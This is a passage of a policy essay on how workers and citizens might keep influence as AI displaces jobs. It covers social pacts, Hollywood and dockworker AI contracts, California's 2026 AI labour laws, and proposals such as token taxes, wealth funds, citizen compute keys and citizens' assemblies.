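Many governments kept consulting unions as membership fell, which suggests that influence does not simply follow strength. Baccaro and Simoni (2008), in *Policy concertation in Europe*, found no general retreat from involving unions and employers in policy between 1974 and 2003. In several countries this involvement led to social pacts, national deals on matters such as wages, taxes and pensions.

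Ireland made eight successive pacts over two decades, starting in 1987, when it had high unemployment, large public debts and a minority government. Unions agreed to hold down wages, and the government cut income taxes. Italian governments made a series of deals with the three main union confederations between 1992 and 1998, including a 1995 pension reform that the main employers' association didn't sign.

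In *Social Pacts as Coalitions of the Weak and Moderate*, Baccaro and Lim (2007) compare these two countries with South Korea and conclude that pacts began as deals between a weak government in a crisis and the more moderate part of the union movement. The pacts lasted only if organized employers came to support them fully. The unions' consent made unpopular reforms easier to pass. *Political economy della concertazione sociale* adds that democratic procedures may have become more important to such deals than disciplined, centralized unions. These procedures gave reforms legitimacy and let union leaders change members' minds.

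That is encouraging for groups without work to withhold, since a government might also want the consent of a large association of displaced people. But the Italian unions could still organize mass protests. In 2002, the government agreed with two of the three confederations to make dismissals easier. The largest, the CGIL, refused to sign and called on workers to protest. So many did that the government never carried out the change.

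The unions' gains from the pacts are disputed. Italy might have had higher inflation and more expensive public debt without them, but years of wage restraint left many households struggling to cover ordinary expenses. Despite their place in national negotiations, Irish unions failed to win a legal right to recognition by employers, and their density fell from 53 percent in 1987 to 35 percent in 2007. In Britain, where governments offered unions no comparable role, density fell from 44 to 29 percent. Irish public employees did better, earning about 22 percent more by 2006 than private employees with similar qualifications.

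The Irish system collapsed soon after the property crash of 2008. The government wanted pay cuts as well as restraint, and when the unions refused, it imposed a 7.5 percent pension levy on public employees without their agreement. Baccaro and Regan (2014), in *Explaining Social Pacts*, point out that governments across the eurozone had never been weaker than in this crisis, yet they didn't seek new pacts to restore competitiveness. A weak government may want partners, but it can choose groups other than unions.

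### How long do the rights last?

How quickly workers lost institutional influence depended partly on what a government or employer had to do to remove it. An Irish government could end two decades of partnership within months by acting alone. British governments had to change the law, which took longer. Between 1979 and 1997, Conservative governments passed six major acts that made strikes harder to organize and banned contracts requiring workers to join a union. These governments also supported employers who wanted to stop bargaining. Bargaining coverage fell from 70 percent in 1984 to 40 percent in 1998. The Labour government that followed kept most of these laws, but added a minimum wage and a right to union recognition where a majority of workers voted for it.

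German works councils declined more slowly. Their coverage of the private sector fell from 52.4 percent in 1981 to 41.6 percent in 1994 and to slightly less than 40 percent by 2005. They covered 41 percent of workers in 2015, which suggests that the decline had roughly stopped, although this figure comes from a different source that may count coverage differently. Coverage by sector agreements fell faster, from 72 percent of workers in 1995 to 57 percent in 2006.

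Legal rights have often outlasted the union strength that won them by several decades, but their practical value can fall much sooner. German opening clauses went from an exception to normal practice in about five years, and Swedish unions lost 8 percent of their members in two years. The rights that lasted best were written into law, cost the state little and didn't need a union to renegotiate them every few years.

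All of this happened while most adults had jobs, and the rights depend on employment. Employees elect the works council, so a firm that employs nobody has no council. An extended agreement covers no one in an industry where AI does all the work, and an unemployment fund can't insure wages that people no longer earn. If AI replaced work over ten or twenty years, these rights could slow dismissals and give the remaining employees some say over retraining and pay. A pension, by contrast, continues after a person's last job ends.

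## What have unions won on AI, and by what means?

In 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly over AI, and both won limits on how studios could use it. American unions have since negotiated AI clauses in other industries and persuaded California to pass several laws. They won the contracts mostly through economic leverage and the laws mostly through organizational power. Most of these contracts and laws regulate how employers use AI, and only a few stop employers from replacing people with it.

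### Hollywood's contracts

The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio has to tell a writer if material it gives her came from AI and can't require her to use AI. AI-generated text doesn't count as a writer's work, so it can't take away her credit. But studios may still generate scripts with AI, and the contract left open whether they may train AI on writers' work. The contract protected jobs most directly through a term unrelated to AI, which set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, the groups that plan television series.

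The WGA's 2026 contract, which runs to May 2030, kept the 2023 protections and added one, according to the union's summary. If a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers. The Guild gets no right to refuse the license or insist on payment.

Negotiators reached this deal within weeks, in contrast to the long fight of 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Their main concern was the writers' health fund, which was short of money partly because industry job cuts had left more members relying on credits that extend their insurance between jobs. Studios agreed to contribute $280 million more over four years, but the Guild accepted stricter rules. From 2027, a writer will have to make $200,000 to earn her first credit of the year, up from about $47,000.

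The Guild is therefore cutting back help for members between jobs while more of them need it. A union whose members were losing work to AI would face the same problem if it paid for such help from contributions on wages.

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, won a rule in 2023 requiring studios to get an actor's consent before using a digital replica of her. Its 2026 contract goes further on synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying a particular person. Producers accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declared they "do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role" unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026).

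The union can enforce this intention, even though it is weaker than a promise. A producer must notify the union, bargain with it and prove that the synthetic performer adds the required value, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If they can't agree, the union can ask an arbitrator to award damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned. If damages were capped at an actor's normal pay, a studio would lose little by breaking the rule.

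The test is vague. An arbitrator may have to decide whether a synthetic performer improves a film or only saves money. Some members thought the contract would do little to constrain the studios. Screen Daily reports that it won 91.4 percent of the vote, but an unsigned trade report, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, puts turnout at only 19.3 percent of eligible members. The trade report also says the union can't call a strike over synthetic performers until 2030. The studios had made longer contracts their top priority in that year's negotiations to avoid a repeat of the 2023 strikes.

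Both unions' leverage in 2026 therefore came largely from their earlier strikes. American strikes have won workers less since the 1980s, though Hollywood looks like an exception. But the unions agreed not to strike for four years, and AI-generated film may improve enough in that time to make their next strike less costly for studios.

### Docks, newsrooms and games

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have gone furthest in restricting the machines themselves. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days in October 2024 and closed ports from Maine to Texas. Their contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and lets employers add semi-automated equipment only on agreed staffing terms. The dockworkers relied almost entirely on economic leverage, since importers lose money every day that ships can't unload. The ban expires with the contract in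 September 2030 unless the union can renew it.

Other unions have used contracts to control particular AI tools. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (July 2026) reports that the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. When managers at Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, the union forced them into arbitration, and the managers dismantled the tools. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, the contract requires AI to support workers and not replace them. Managers must also notify the union and negotiate before they deploy new AI tools.

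Politico's journalists used an institutional right, a contract they could already enforce, so they didn't need to stop work. But a say over new tools doesn't oblige an employer to keep its staff or replace reporters who quit.

These clauses also cover few of the workers whose jobs AI can most easily do. Unions represented about 36 percent of workers in education, training and library jobs in 2025, but only 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. Axios reports that AI protections are spreading fastest in industries with long union histories, such as manufacturing, journalism and entertainment. Some software engineers have begun to organize after seeing good performers suddenly lose their jobs. They are starting late, because unions are easier to build when employers are competing for workers.

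### How California limited firing by algorithm

Most workers have no union contract, so unions can protect them only through the law. In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required a person to oversee any decision by software to fire or discipline someone. It would also have regulated many other decisions, defined in LegiScan's *Bill Text* to include anything that materially affects a worker's pay, hours, hiring, promotion, tasks or safety.

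Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October. He called its restrictions "overly broad" and objected to notice requirements that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also wanted to see first how well forthcoming state privacy regulations worked. The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, promised to consider the governor's objections and return with a new proposal in 2026.

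The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state branch of the AFL-CIO, co-sponsored the new bill with the Teamsters and made it part of a larger package. In February 2026, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, held a press conference with AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and labor leaders from Iowa, Georgia, North Carolina and Nevada. Some of these states vote early in presidential primaries or want to, and most observers expected Newsom to run for president in 2028. CalMatters' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026) reports that Gonzalez warned union members wouldn't have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored the threat to their jobs.

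This was a threat to withhold unpaid campaign work. People without jobs could make the same threat if they were organized and candidates still needed volunteers to talk to voters.

Newsom had financial reasons to resist. California faced a projected deficit of $18 billion and increasingly relied on AI for tax revenue. A consultant to a state assembly committee said that hurting the industry's "bottom line" would also hurt the state. This is a small example of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about taxes.

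On September 30, his last day to act on the year's bills, Newsom signed several of the unions' AI bills and vetoed two others. Unions won seven of the nine they wanted, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), but the bills had become weaker by then. The table compares three of the new laws with what unions originally sought, as the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom* (2026) described it in February. For SB 947, the comparison is with the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025.

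| Law | What unions first sought | What Newsom signed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947, on firing and discipline | Rules for nearly every employment decision that uses software, covering contractors as well as employees, usually with notice in advance | Rules for firing and discipline only, covering employees only, with notice afterwards |
| SB 951, on layoffs | 90 days' notice of AI-related layoffs that affect 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce | More detail in the layoff notices that state law already required |
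| AB 1331, on surveillance | A right to remove tracking tools in bathrooms and some staff-only areas | A ban on surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms |

SB 947 takes effect in July 2027. When an employer relies "primarily" on software to fire or discipline someone, the law requires a person to first check the software's output against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer can't use output that this person finds inaccurate or can't confirm, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

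Earlier drafts of the bill would have let workers sue their employers and obtain a copy of the past year's data about themselves. Legislators removed the right to sue and replaced the copy with a description, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but the civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company could easily afford. "It should be a stronger bill", Gonzalez said, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026).

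The law also doesn't stop an employer from dismissing someone because AI can do her job, as long as a person makes the decision. A union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement, so it could trade them for something its members value more.

From January 2027, SB 951 requires layoff notices to identify the jobs an employer is automating and the kind of technology it is using, and the state will publish summaries. This should give unions and researchers better evidence than today's counts of AI layoffs.

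#### Laws that require a person

Some less prominent laws do restrict replacement. Earlier in September, Newsom signed one that bars the California State University system from replacing faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be people. A third law makes businesses provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) says unions of faculty, teachers and communications workers sponsored these bills.

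Such laws can preserve economic leverage as well as jobs. If a school district can't legally use AI to teach classes, teachers can still close its schools by striking. Unions may find these laws easier to win in public services, where no cheaper competitor can take the customers. But the leverage would last only as long as the law did.

#### Did the unions' threat work?

Newsom vetoed one bill on automated firing and signed another less than a year later, but the unions' threat over his presidential campaign may not have been decisive. The second bill was much narrower, as he had asked, and McNerney had offered to rework it almost four months before the threat. Public opinion also favored regulation. In a Gallup poll published in September 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules to protect them from AI even if these slowed innovation.

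Newsom still vetoed two of the nine bills, so the threat had limits. The unions probably had more influence on whether he signed a law than on how much it required. But their organizing reached workers their contracts couldn't, because SB 947 will cover employees across the state, most of whom don't belong to a union.

### Defeats and the 2026 elections

The two bills that Newsom vetoed concerned health care. One would have stopped employers from replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have protected health workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation. A bill to protect truckers from autonomous vehicles also failed in 2025, after two earlier vetoes by Newsom. Businesses have more reason to fight a ban on replacing workers than a rule about how to fire them, because a ban threatens their savings more.

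Unions have done worse in Washington. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supports several federal bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act, but Congress has made little progress on them. Lauren McFerran, its leader, blames the industry's lobbying budgets and calls the fight "a classic people versus money issue". President Trump and some Republicans in Congress have also tried to discourage states from regulating AI.

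The industry also put a lot of money into the November 2026 elections. By early that year, one political committee, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million, some of it from backers of OpenAI. To match that, a union charging 1 percent of wages would need to spend a full year's dues from about 170,000 members with median earnings, leaving nothing for bargaining. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up its own committees.

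Unions' main advantage was their campaign volunteers. "AI still can't ring a doorbell", the columnist Anita Chabria wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations*. She also pointed out that unions can credibly threaten to withhold volunteers from a Democrat in a primary, where they can support someone else, but that the threat is much less credible in a general election against a Republican they like even less.

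That may be why the AFL-CIO directed its threat at the 2028 presidential primaries rather than the midterms. Voters showed widespread hostility to AI in November 2026, but on this evidence unions deserve little of the credit. Residents in many places had organized against data centers for their own reasons, such as water use, noise and electricity bills, and some of the unions most involved with data centers supported them being built.

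### Why unions disagree about data centers

Data centers give building-trades unions well-paid work. They also give these unions leverage, because AI companies can't expand without new buildings and power connections. In June 2026, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions attended the groundbreaking for a 1.4-gigawatt data center that Oracle and OpenAI planned in Saline Township, Michigan, a project many residents opposed. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its members to lobby Congress against construction bans, which the union says "would eliminate good-paying union jobs".

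Unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants support the opposite policy, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. The bill would pause data center construction until the federal government had established safeguards. Few members of these unions would ever work on a data center, but AI running in one might take over part of their jobs.

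The AFL-CIO includes unions on both sides of the moratorium debate. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that Shuler appeared with Sanders and other union leaders to call the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous", though she opposes the moratorium and prefers other limits on AI. Her position keeps the federation together but gives up the measure that would most directly slow the industry.

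Sanders's political adviser, Faiz Shakir, argues that the construction jobs are a "short-term infusion" that could eliminate many more long-term jobs elsewhere. An electrician could reasonably answer that her local can't control whether AI replaces accountants. If her union refused the work, a nonunion contractor might take it, or the company might build in another state. She would lose wages immediately, while the benefit to accountants would be uncertain.

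The building trades could ask for more than construction jobs. If an AI company urgently needs a union's members, the union could make its cooperation depend on help for displaced workers, such as a contribution to a retraining fund. Members would lose far less this way than by refusing the work. But the electricians' campaign appeals to members' interest in their own jobs, and any union that added demands on behalf of other workers would have to persuade its members that these were worth a delay.

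AI companies also give unions money. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic provided $23 million for an AI training center run by the American Federation of Teachers. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, says the aim is to put teachers in charge of how schools use AI. Some activists object that leaders made the decision without an informed debate among members. The money could make the union more capable, but it also gives the union a reason to stay on good terms with companies it may need to oppose.

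### Who keeps leverage as AI spreads?

Electricians will probably keep their leverage as long as AI companies are building quickly and robots can't do the wiring. That leverage would shrink if construction slowed, even if AI kept spreading. Dockworkers can still stop trade, but automated terminals already operate in other countries. Employers therefore need dockworkers partly because the union's contract bans such terminals. If a strike failed in 2030, dockworkers could lose both the contract and their leverage.

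Neither group can easily use its leverage for anyone else. Contracts usually bar strikes during their term. The 1947 law that allowed states to pass right-to-work laws also prohibits most American unions from striking in support of workers at another company. Some proposals for bargaining reform would lift that prohibition.

Swedish law is more permissive of sympathy strikes. When mechanics at Tesla's Swedish workshops went on strike in 2023 for a collective agreement, dockworkers refused to unload the company's cars and electricians stopped servicing its charging stations. Their help kept up the pressure, but Tesla still hadn't signed an agreement two years later. The Swedish workers also shared an interest in defending collective agreements, which protect all of them. American electricians would have less in common with office workers who had never belonged to a union.

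The staff of AI laboratories may have the most direct leverage over AI, because their skills are scarce and employers compete fiercely to hire them. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The employees had no union, but a single clear demand and Microsoft's offer of jobs made it easy to act together.

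In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows that many people in the industry will take a public position on issues beyond their own pay. But signing a statement doesn't withhold any work, and a company can ignore the statement unless it thinks some signers might quit or refuse a task.

Carrying out such a threat would be harder than it was in 2023. Altman's return protected the employees' jobs and the value of their shares, whereas slowing AI development to help other workers could put both at risk. Staff at one company would also worry that a competitor would move ahead, so they would need to coordinate with staff at other companies. A union or professional association could help them do that, but few computer workers belong to one.

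The leverage of laboratory staff may not last long either. AI laboratories are trying to automate research and programming, and each success makes them less dependent on some of the people who might object. If staff want to use their leverage on behalf of other workers, they will probably have to act while their employers still need them.

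## What could give people a voice without bargaining power?

Dockworkers, electricians and AI researchers have leverage over AI because someone needs their work, and all of them could lose that leverage. Unions, economists and technology executives have proposed other ways for people to influence companies and governments. Some proposals would strengthen workers while they still have jobs. Others would give people money, a say in policy or control over some of the country's computing power, whether or not they work.

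The table compares the proposals by whether they need people to be employed, who could revoke them, and what those revoking them would lose. An employer can't easily ignore a strike, because the employer loses money every day it lasts. But if a government can cancel a right without losing anything, that right depends on the government's goodwill.

| Proposal | Does it need people to be employed? | Who could revoke or defeat it? | What would that cost them? |
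|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral bargaining and industry standards boards | Yes, or at least working | Legislatures, courts, sometimes voters in a referendum | Strikes and lost votes while workers are needed, little afterwards |
| Associations financed by services | No, but members need money to spend | Business partners, regulators, cheaper competitors | Lost customers |
| Taxes on AI use | No | Legislatures | Lost revenue |
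| Public wealth funds that pay dividends | No | Legislatures, unless a constitution stops them | Lost votes |
| A personal key to computing power | No | Whoever controls the chips or the list of keys | Idle computers, if nobody can bypass the keys |
| Citizens' assemblies | No | The government that called them | Embarrassment, perhaps votes |
| Consumer boycotts | No, but people need money to spend | Companies that can wait | Lost sales and reputation |
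| Data boycotts | No | Companies that can get data elsewhere | A worse product |

### Bargaining for a whole industry

In sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate with many employers at once to set common standards across an industry or region. This kind of bargaining has not traditionally been part of American labor law, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*. An industry standards board is a public body on which workers, employers and the government jointly set minimum standards. Six states and three cities have such boards, according to the Center for American Progress' *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining*. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* proposes boards that would set binding pay floors and oversee how employers use technology.

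Industry-wide rules can stop competitors from undercutting a firm that keeps its workers, which a contract with that firm alone can't do. Suppose two insurers each employ 1,000 people to handle claims, and AI could do the work for half the cost. If a union persuades only one insurer to keep its staff, the other can use AI, charge less and take its customers. A rule that made both keep their staff would prevent this. It would remove some of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to push people out of work, though a foreign insurer not bound by the rule could still undercut both.

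Two American think tanks published arguments for sectoral bargaining in late 2026. In October, Aurelia Glass argued in the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* that high union density sometimes isn't enough to protect workers when technology changes, and that sectoral bargaining can help. In November, Patrick Oakford proposed in the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* that Congress let states write their own rules for bargaining with several employers over AI. The National Labor Relations Act largely prevents states from setting rules for private-sector bargaining, and courts have read that restriction broadly.

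Massachusetts and California are already trying sectoral bargaining for rideshare drivers, whom the federal act doesn't cover. This lets drivers bargain without being employees in the usual sense, but it still depends on companies needing drivers, and a company that runs only driverless taxis doesn't need any.

Employers can also fight a board before it does anything. In 2022, California created a council to set pay and conditions in fast-food restaurants. Restaurant companies collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold. A compromise the next year gave workers a minimum wage of $20 an hour but narrowed the council's powers.

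Union supporters disagree about how far to rely on such boards. Harvard's Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide FAQ* (2026) recommends sectoral standards only as a complement to bargaining at individual workplaces. A law review article, *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* (2026), treats industry councils as one of several union-backed state policies that are eroding the federal labor act. If a public board sets their pay, workers may also see less reason to pay union dues, as they did in France.

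A more modest proposal would require companies with 500 or more employees to notify and consult their workers before introducing AI that affects pay, hours or conditions. The employer would have to explain the system's purpose, discuss it in good faith and answer workers' concerns in writing, according to Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box*. But the employer would still make the final decision.

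None of these proposals gives a voice to people without work. Their supporters mostly hope to keep people in work. The Common Dreams opinion article *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence* criticizes unions' traditional approach of negotiating severance pay after a machine has replaced people. It argues that workers should instead bargain over how employers introduce AI, and it calls planning for mass job loss and small stipends defeatist. Such bargaining could keep many people employed if AI works best alongside them. If AI works better without them, a union can delay replacement only while a dispute would cost the employer more than the AI would save.

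### Organizations that don't depend on wages

People without jobs would still need organizations, and those organizations would need funding. An association of displaced people could earn commissions from companies that sell to its members, as AARP does. If ten million members each spent $1,000 a year with these companies and the association received a 2 percent commission, it would earn $200 million a year, more than the AI industry's largest political committee had raised by early 2026.

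The weakness of this model is that members may need the service more than they need the association. In nineteenth-century Britain, millions of workers paid small contributions to friendly societies, mutual organizations that provided sick pay and covered funeral costs. The National Insurance Act of 1911 gave these societies a role in running the new compulsory health insurance. In 1948 the government took over the insurance, and the societies lost much of their purpose. Most members now had better cover, so they had little reason to fight the change.

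Something similar happened to the Freelancers Union, which represents independent workers in the United States. It set up a company that insured about 25,000 people in New York, then closed it in 2014 after a new federal health law changed the insurance market.

Help with public benefits might be harder to replace than a discount. Someone who wins an appeal with an association's help learns which rules hurt her and meets other people in the same position. Local welfare rights groups recruited this way in the 1960s, until states simplified the benefits and the groups had less to offer. A government could simplify benefits again, and people displaced by AI might be better off even as their association shrank.

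### Taxing AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and AI companies charge for. The tax would be a percentage of the price customers pay for tokens. Each country would tax AI use within its borders, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue.

AI companies could underreport the tokens they sold, so the cloud company whose computers run the model would try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use for that kind of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to AI companies that own their data centers, but such a company would in effect be auditing itself unless the government sent its own inspectors. Irwin and colleagues leave the problem of organizations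 that run models on their own machines for future research.

They would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore seem to owe no token tax on that use, because the AI would be a business input. If most AI does work inside companies, a tax on the tokens consumers buy could miss much of the income that used to go to workers.

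A government that relied on this tax would lose money by repealing it, so it would have its own reason to keep it. That would protect the government's revenue but not citizens' share of it, because legislators could keep the tax and spend the proceeds on the army.

A public wealth fund would give citizens a claim on companies instead of a share of sales. In 2021, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a fund that would pay every adult. It would be financed by an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of private land. Shares usually carry votes, so citizens would have some say in how the companies used AI if they could instruct the fund how to vote. If ministers decided instead, the fund would mainly give the government more power over companies.

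### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has run the longest American test of such a fund. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into the Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982, the state has used some of the earnings to pay an annual dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, regardless of work or need.

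For more than three decades, the state followed a formula that distributed roughly half of the fund's average earnings. The dividend was popular enough that politicians rarely threatened it. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the earnings for public services.

Then oil prices collapsed, leaving the state with a huge deficit. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each person got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. It ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year and that a governor can veto it, whatever amount the formula gives.

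Walker suffered politically. He abandoned his campaign for reelection in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends. But Dunleavy couldn't deliver them, because the legislature usually approved less, and a governor can cut an item in the budget but can't add to it, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026). Voters who wanted the old dividend back would have needed to elect a legislative majority that supported it, as well as a governor.

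In April 2026, an Alaska House committee voted 6–5 for a Permanent Fund dividend of about $3,800, which would have used up about half of the state's budget reserve. Three Republicans from the minority then joined the majority to cut it to about $1,500, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The smaller dividend would still have cost about $1 billion, or 15 percent of the state's general-purpose funds. The legislature approved $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, and nearly 600,000 people qualified, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought more than three times as much.

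The journalist Larry Persily sees this as a routine. In the Peninsula Clarion's *Time to stop playing games with politically rich dividend* (2026), he complains that legislators talk up a large dividend in election years and shrink it in the last weeks of budget negotiations. He wants them to put the money into schools, housing and savings instead.

His view suggests that a smaller dividend doesn't prove citizens lost influence. Many Alaskans want better schools, and the fund now supplies most of the state's general-purpose money. Senate leaders argue that without that money the state would need an income or sales tax, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). In effect, residents swapped part of their dividend for public services and lower taxes.

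The swap was much better for high-income residents than for low-income ones. Losing $1,000 takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income, which is why economists have compared the cuts to a regressive tax. An income tax could have raised the same money mostly from people with higher incomes, but Alaska still doesn't have one. Residents had no equal say in who would pay when money ran short, even though they all received the same payment.

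### A resource people could withhold

A dividend gives people money but, unlike a job, nothing they can withhold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest taxing AI services and paying rebates to citizens, but warn that a later government could keep the money. They therefore also want to distribute power, by giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of compute, the processing power that AI runs on. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this control with workers' ability to withhold their labor.

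They don't describe how this would work, but in one possible design, AI chips would contain a secure component that stopped them from running without a recent authorization. Each citizen's key could authorize a fixed amount of computing per month. AI companies would rent these authorizations, probably through brokers, and people would live partly on the rent. In a dispute, an association of keyholders could ask its members not to renew.

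The immediate effect of such a strike would be

Share of computing lost = k × w

Here k is the share of the country's computing that needs citizens' keys, and w is the share of those keys that people withhold. If a quarter of computing needed keys and people withheld 40 percent of them, 10 percent of computing would stop. Companies would shut down their least valuable work first, so they would lose less than 10 percent of what the computers produced.

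A compute strike could fail for some of the same reasons as an ordinary one. As people withheld their keys, the rent for the remaining keys would rise, giving each holdout more reason to give in. People who lived on the rent would need a strike fund. Keyholders would therefore still need to organize, and if they didn't, the right to withhold their keys might give them little more influence than a dividend would.

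Poor people might also sign away their keys. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state-owned companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and a few owners soon controlled much of the economy. A government could forbid permanent sales and limit leases to a few months, much as the law lets people rent out their labor but not sell themselves. It would have to enforce these limits against companies offering large sums for longer leases.

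The most serious threat would come from whoever controlled the hardware. A company might tamper with its chips, use older ones without the secure component, or move work abroad. Better software could also reduce the amount of computing the company needed. The agency that issued keys could cancel its opponents' keys. The government could exempt military and police systems, which it would most want to keep running in a crisis.

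Rivalry between countries would add to the pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect national power to depend on how many AI chips a country has. A government that believed this would be reluctant to let its citizens switch off a tenth of its chips while a rival's kept running. It could present overriding them as a matter of national security, and many voters might agree.

Some communities already have a cruder version of this power. Data centers need land, electricity and usually a local permit, and a community can sometimes block a project by refusing the permit. Towns have the most leverage before construction, because they can rarely shut down a data center once it is running. A state legislature can also take the decision away from the town.

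### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble the population. Members hear evidence, discuss it over several weekends or longer, and recommend policies. Unemployed people are less likely than others to vote in elections, but they have the same chance as anyone else of getting a seat in an assembly. Members also don't have to raise money or build an organization to take part.

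Governments seem to adopt many of the recommendations that assemblies make. In a 2020 review of nearly 300 assemblies and similar bodies, the OECD had information on what happened afterwards in 55 cases. Public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 percent of these cases, all of them in 36 percent, and none in 11 percent. These figures probably overstate how often governments follow assemblies, because organizers are more likely to publicize a success than a failure. Many of the cases also concerned local planning or services, where less was at stake than in a national decision about taxing AI.

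An assembly's influence depends a lot on what it asks for. In a 2018 study, Joan Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory budgeting and other forms of citizen participation in Spanish municipalities. Local governments were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive or challenged existing policy. An income for displaced workers, paid for by AI companies, would be expensive and would challenge existing policy.

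The French climate convention shows that this can happen even after a public promise. President Macron said he would pass on its proposals "without filter", and its 150 citizens produced 149 proposals by June 2020. The government rejected some and weakened many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Governments can also influence the result by setting the rules in advance. In 2004, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. Almost 58 percent of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, but the provincial government had required 60 percent.

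Ireland's assemblies did better. Their recommendations led to referendums in which voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and ended the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018. Politicians had avoided both issues for years, and an assembly let them act with less risk. Neither reform cost the treasury much or took money from a powerful industry, so these successes are weak evidence that an assembly could win a large redistribution of income.

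A permanent citizens' assembly would be harder to ignore than a temporary one. Belgium's German-speaking community created one by law in 2019, with a citizens' council that picks topics for new assemblies. Its parliament can reject a recommendation but has to explain why. An assembly would have more power if it could send a proposal directly to a referendum, because the legislature could no longer stop the proposal by doing nothing.

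### Boycotts of products and data

Consumer boycotts don't depend on a law that a government could repeal. The sociologist Brayden King found that about a quarter of American boycotts that attracted national media attention won some concession from the company. He attributes these concessions mostly to damage to the company's reputation, since most boycotts barely reduce sales. Boycotts that nobody reported on presumably did worse.

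AI companies may be harder to boycott than clothing brands. Much of their revenue comes from other businesses, and a customer who avoids a chatbot may still use a bank or hospital that runs on the same model. People living on a small public income would also have less spending to withdraw. Their spending would matter most to sellers of food, housing and other necessities, which are hard to give up for long.

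In a data boycott, people withhold or delete the information that companies use to train AI. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated such boycotts in 2019 on systems that recommend products or films. They concluded that users could gain more leverage by withdrawing their data than by an ordinary boycott alone. A system that predicts what people will watch needs new information about their tastes, so it gets worse when many users stop supplying it.

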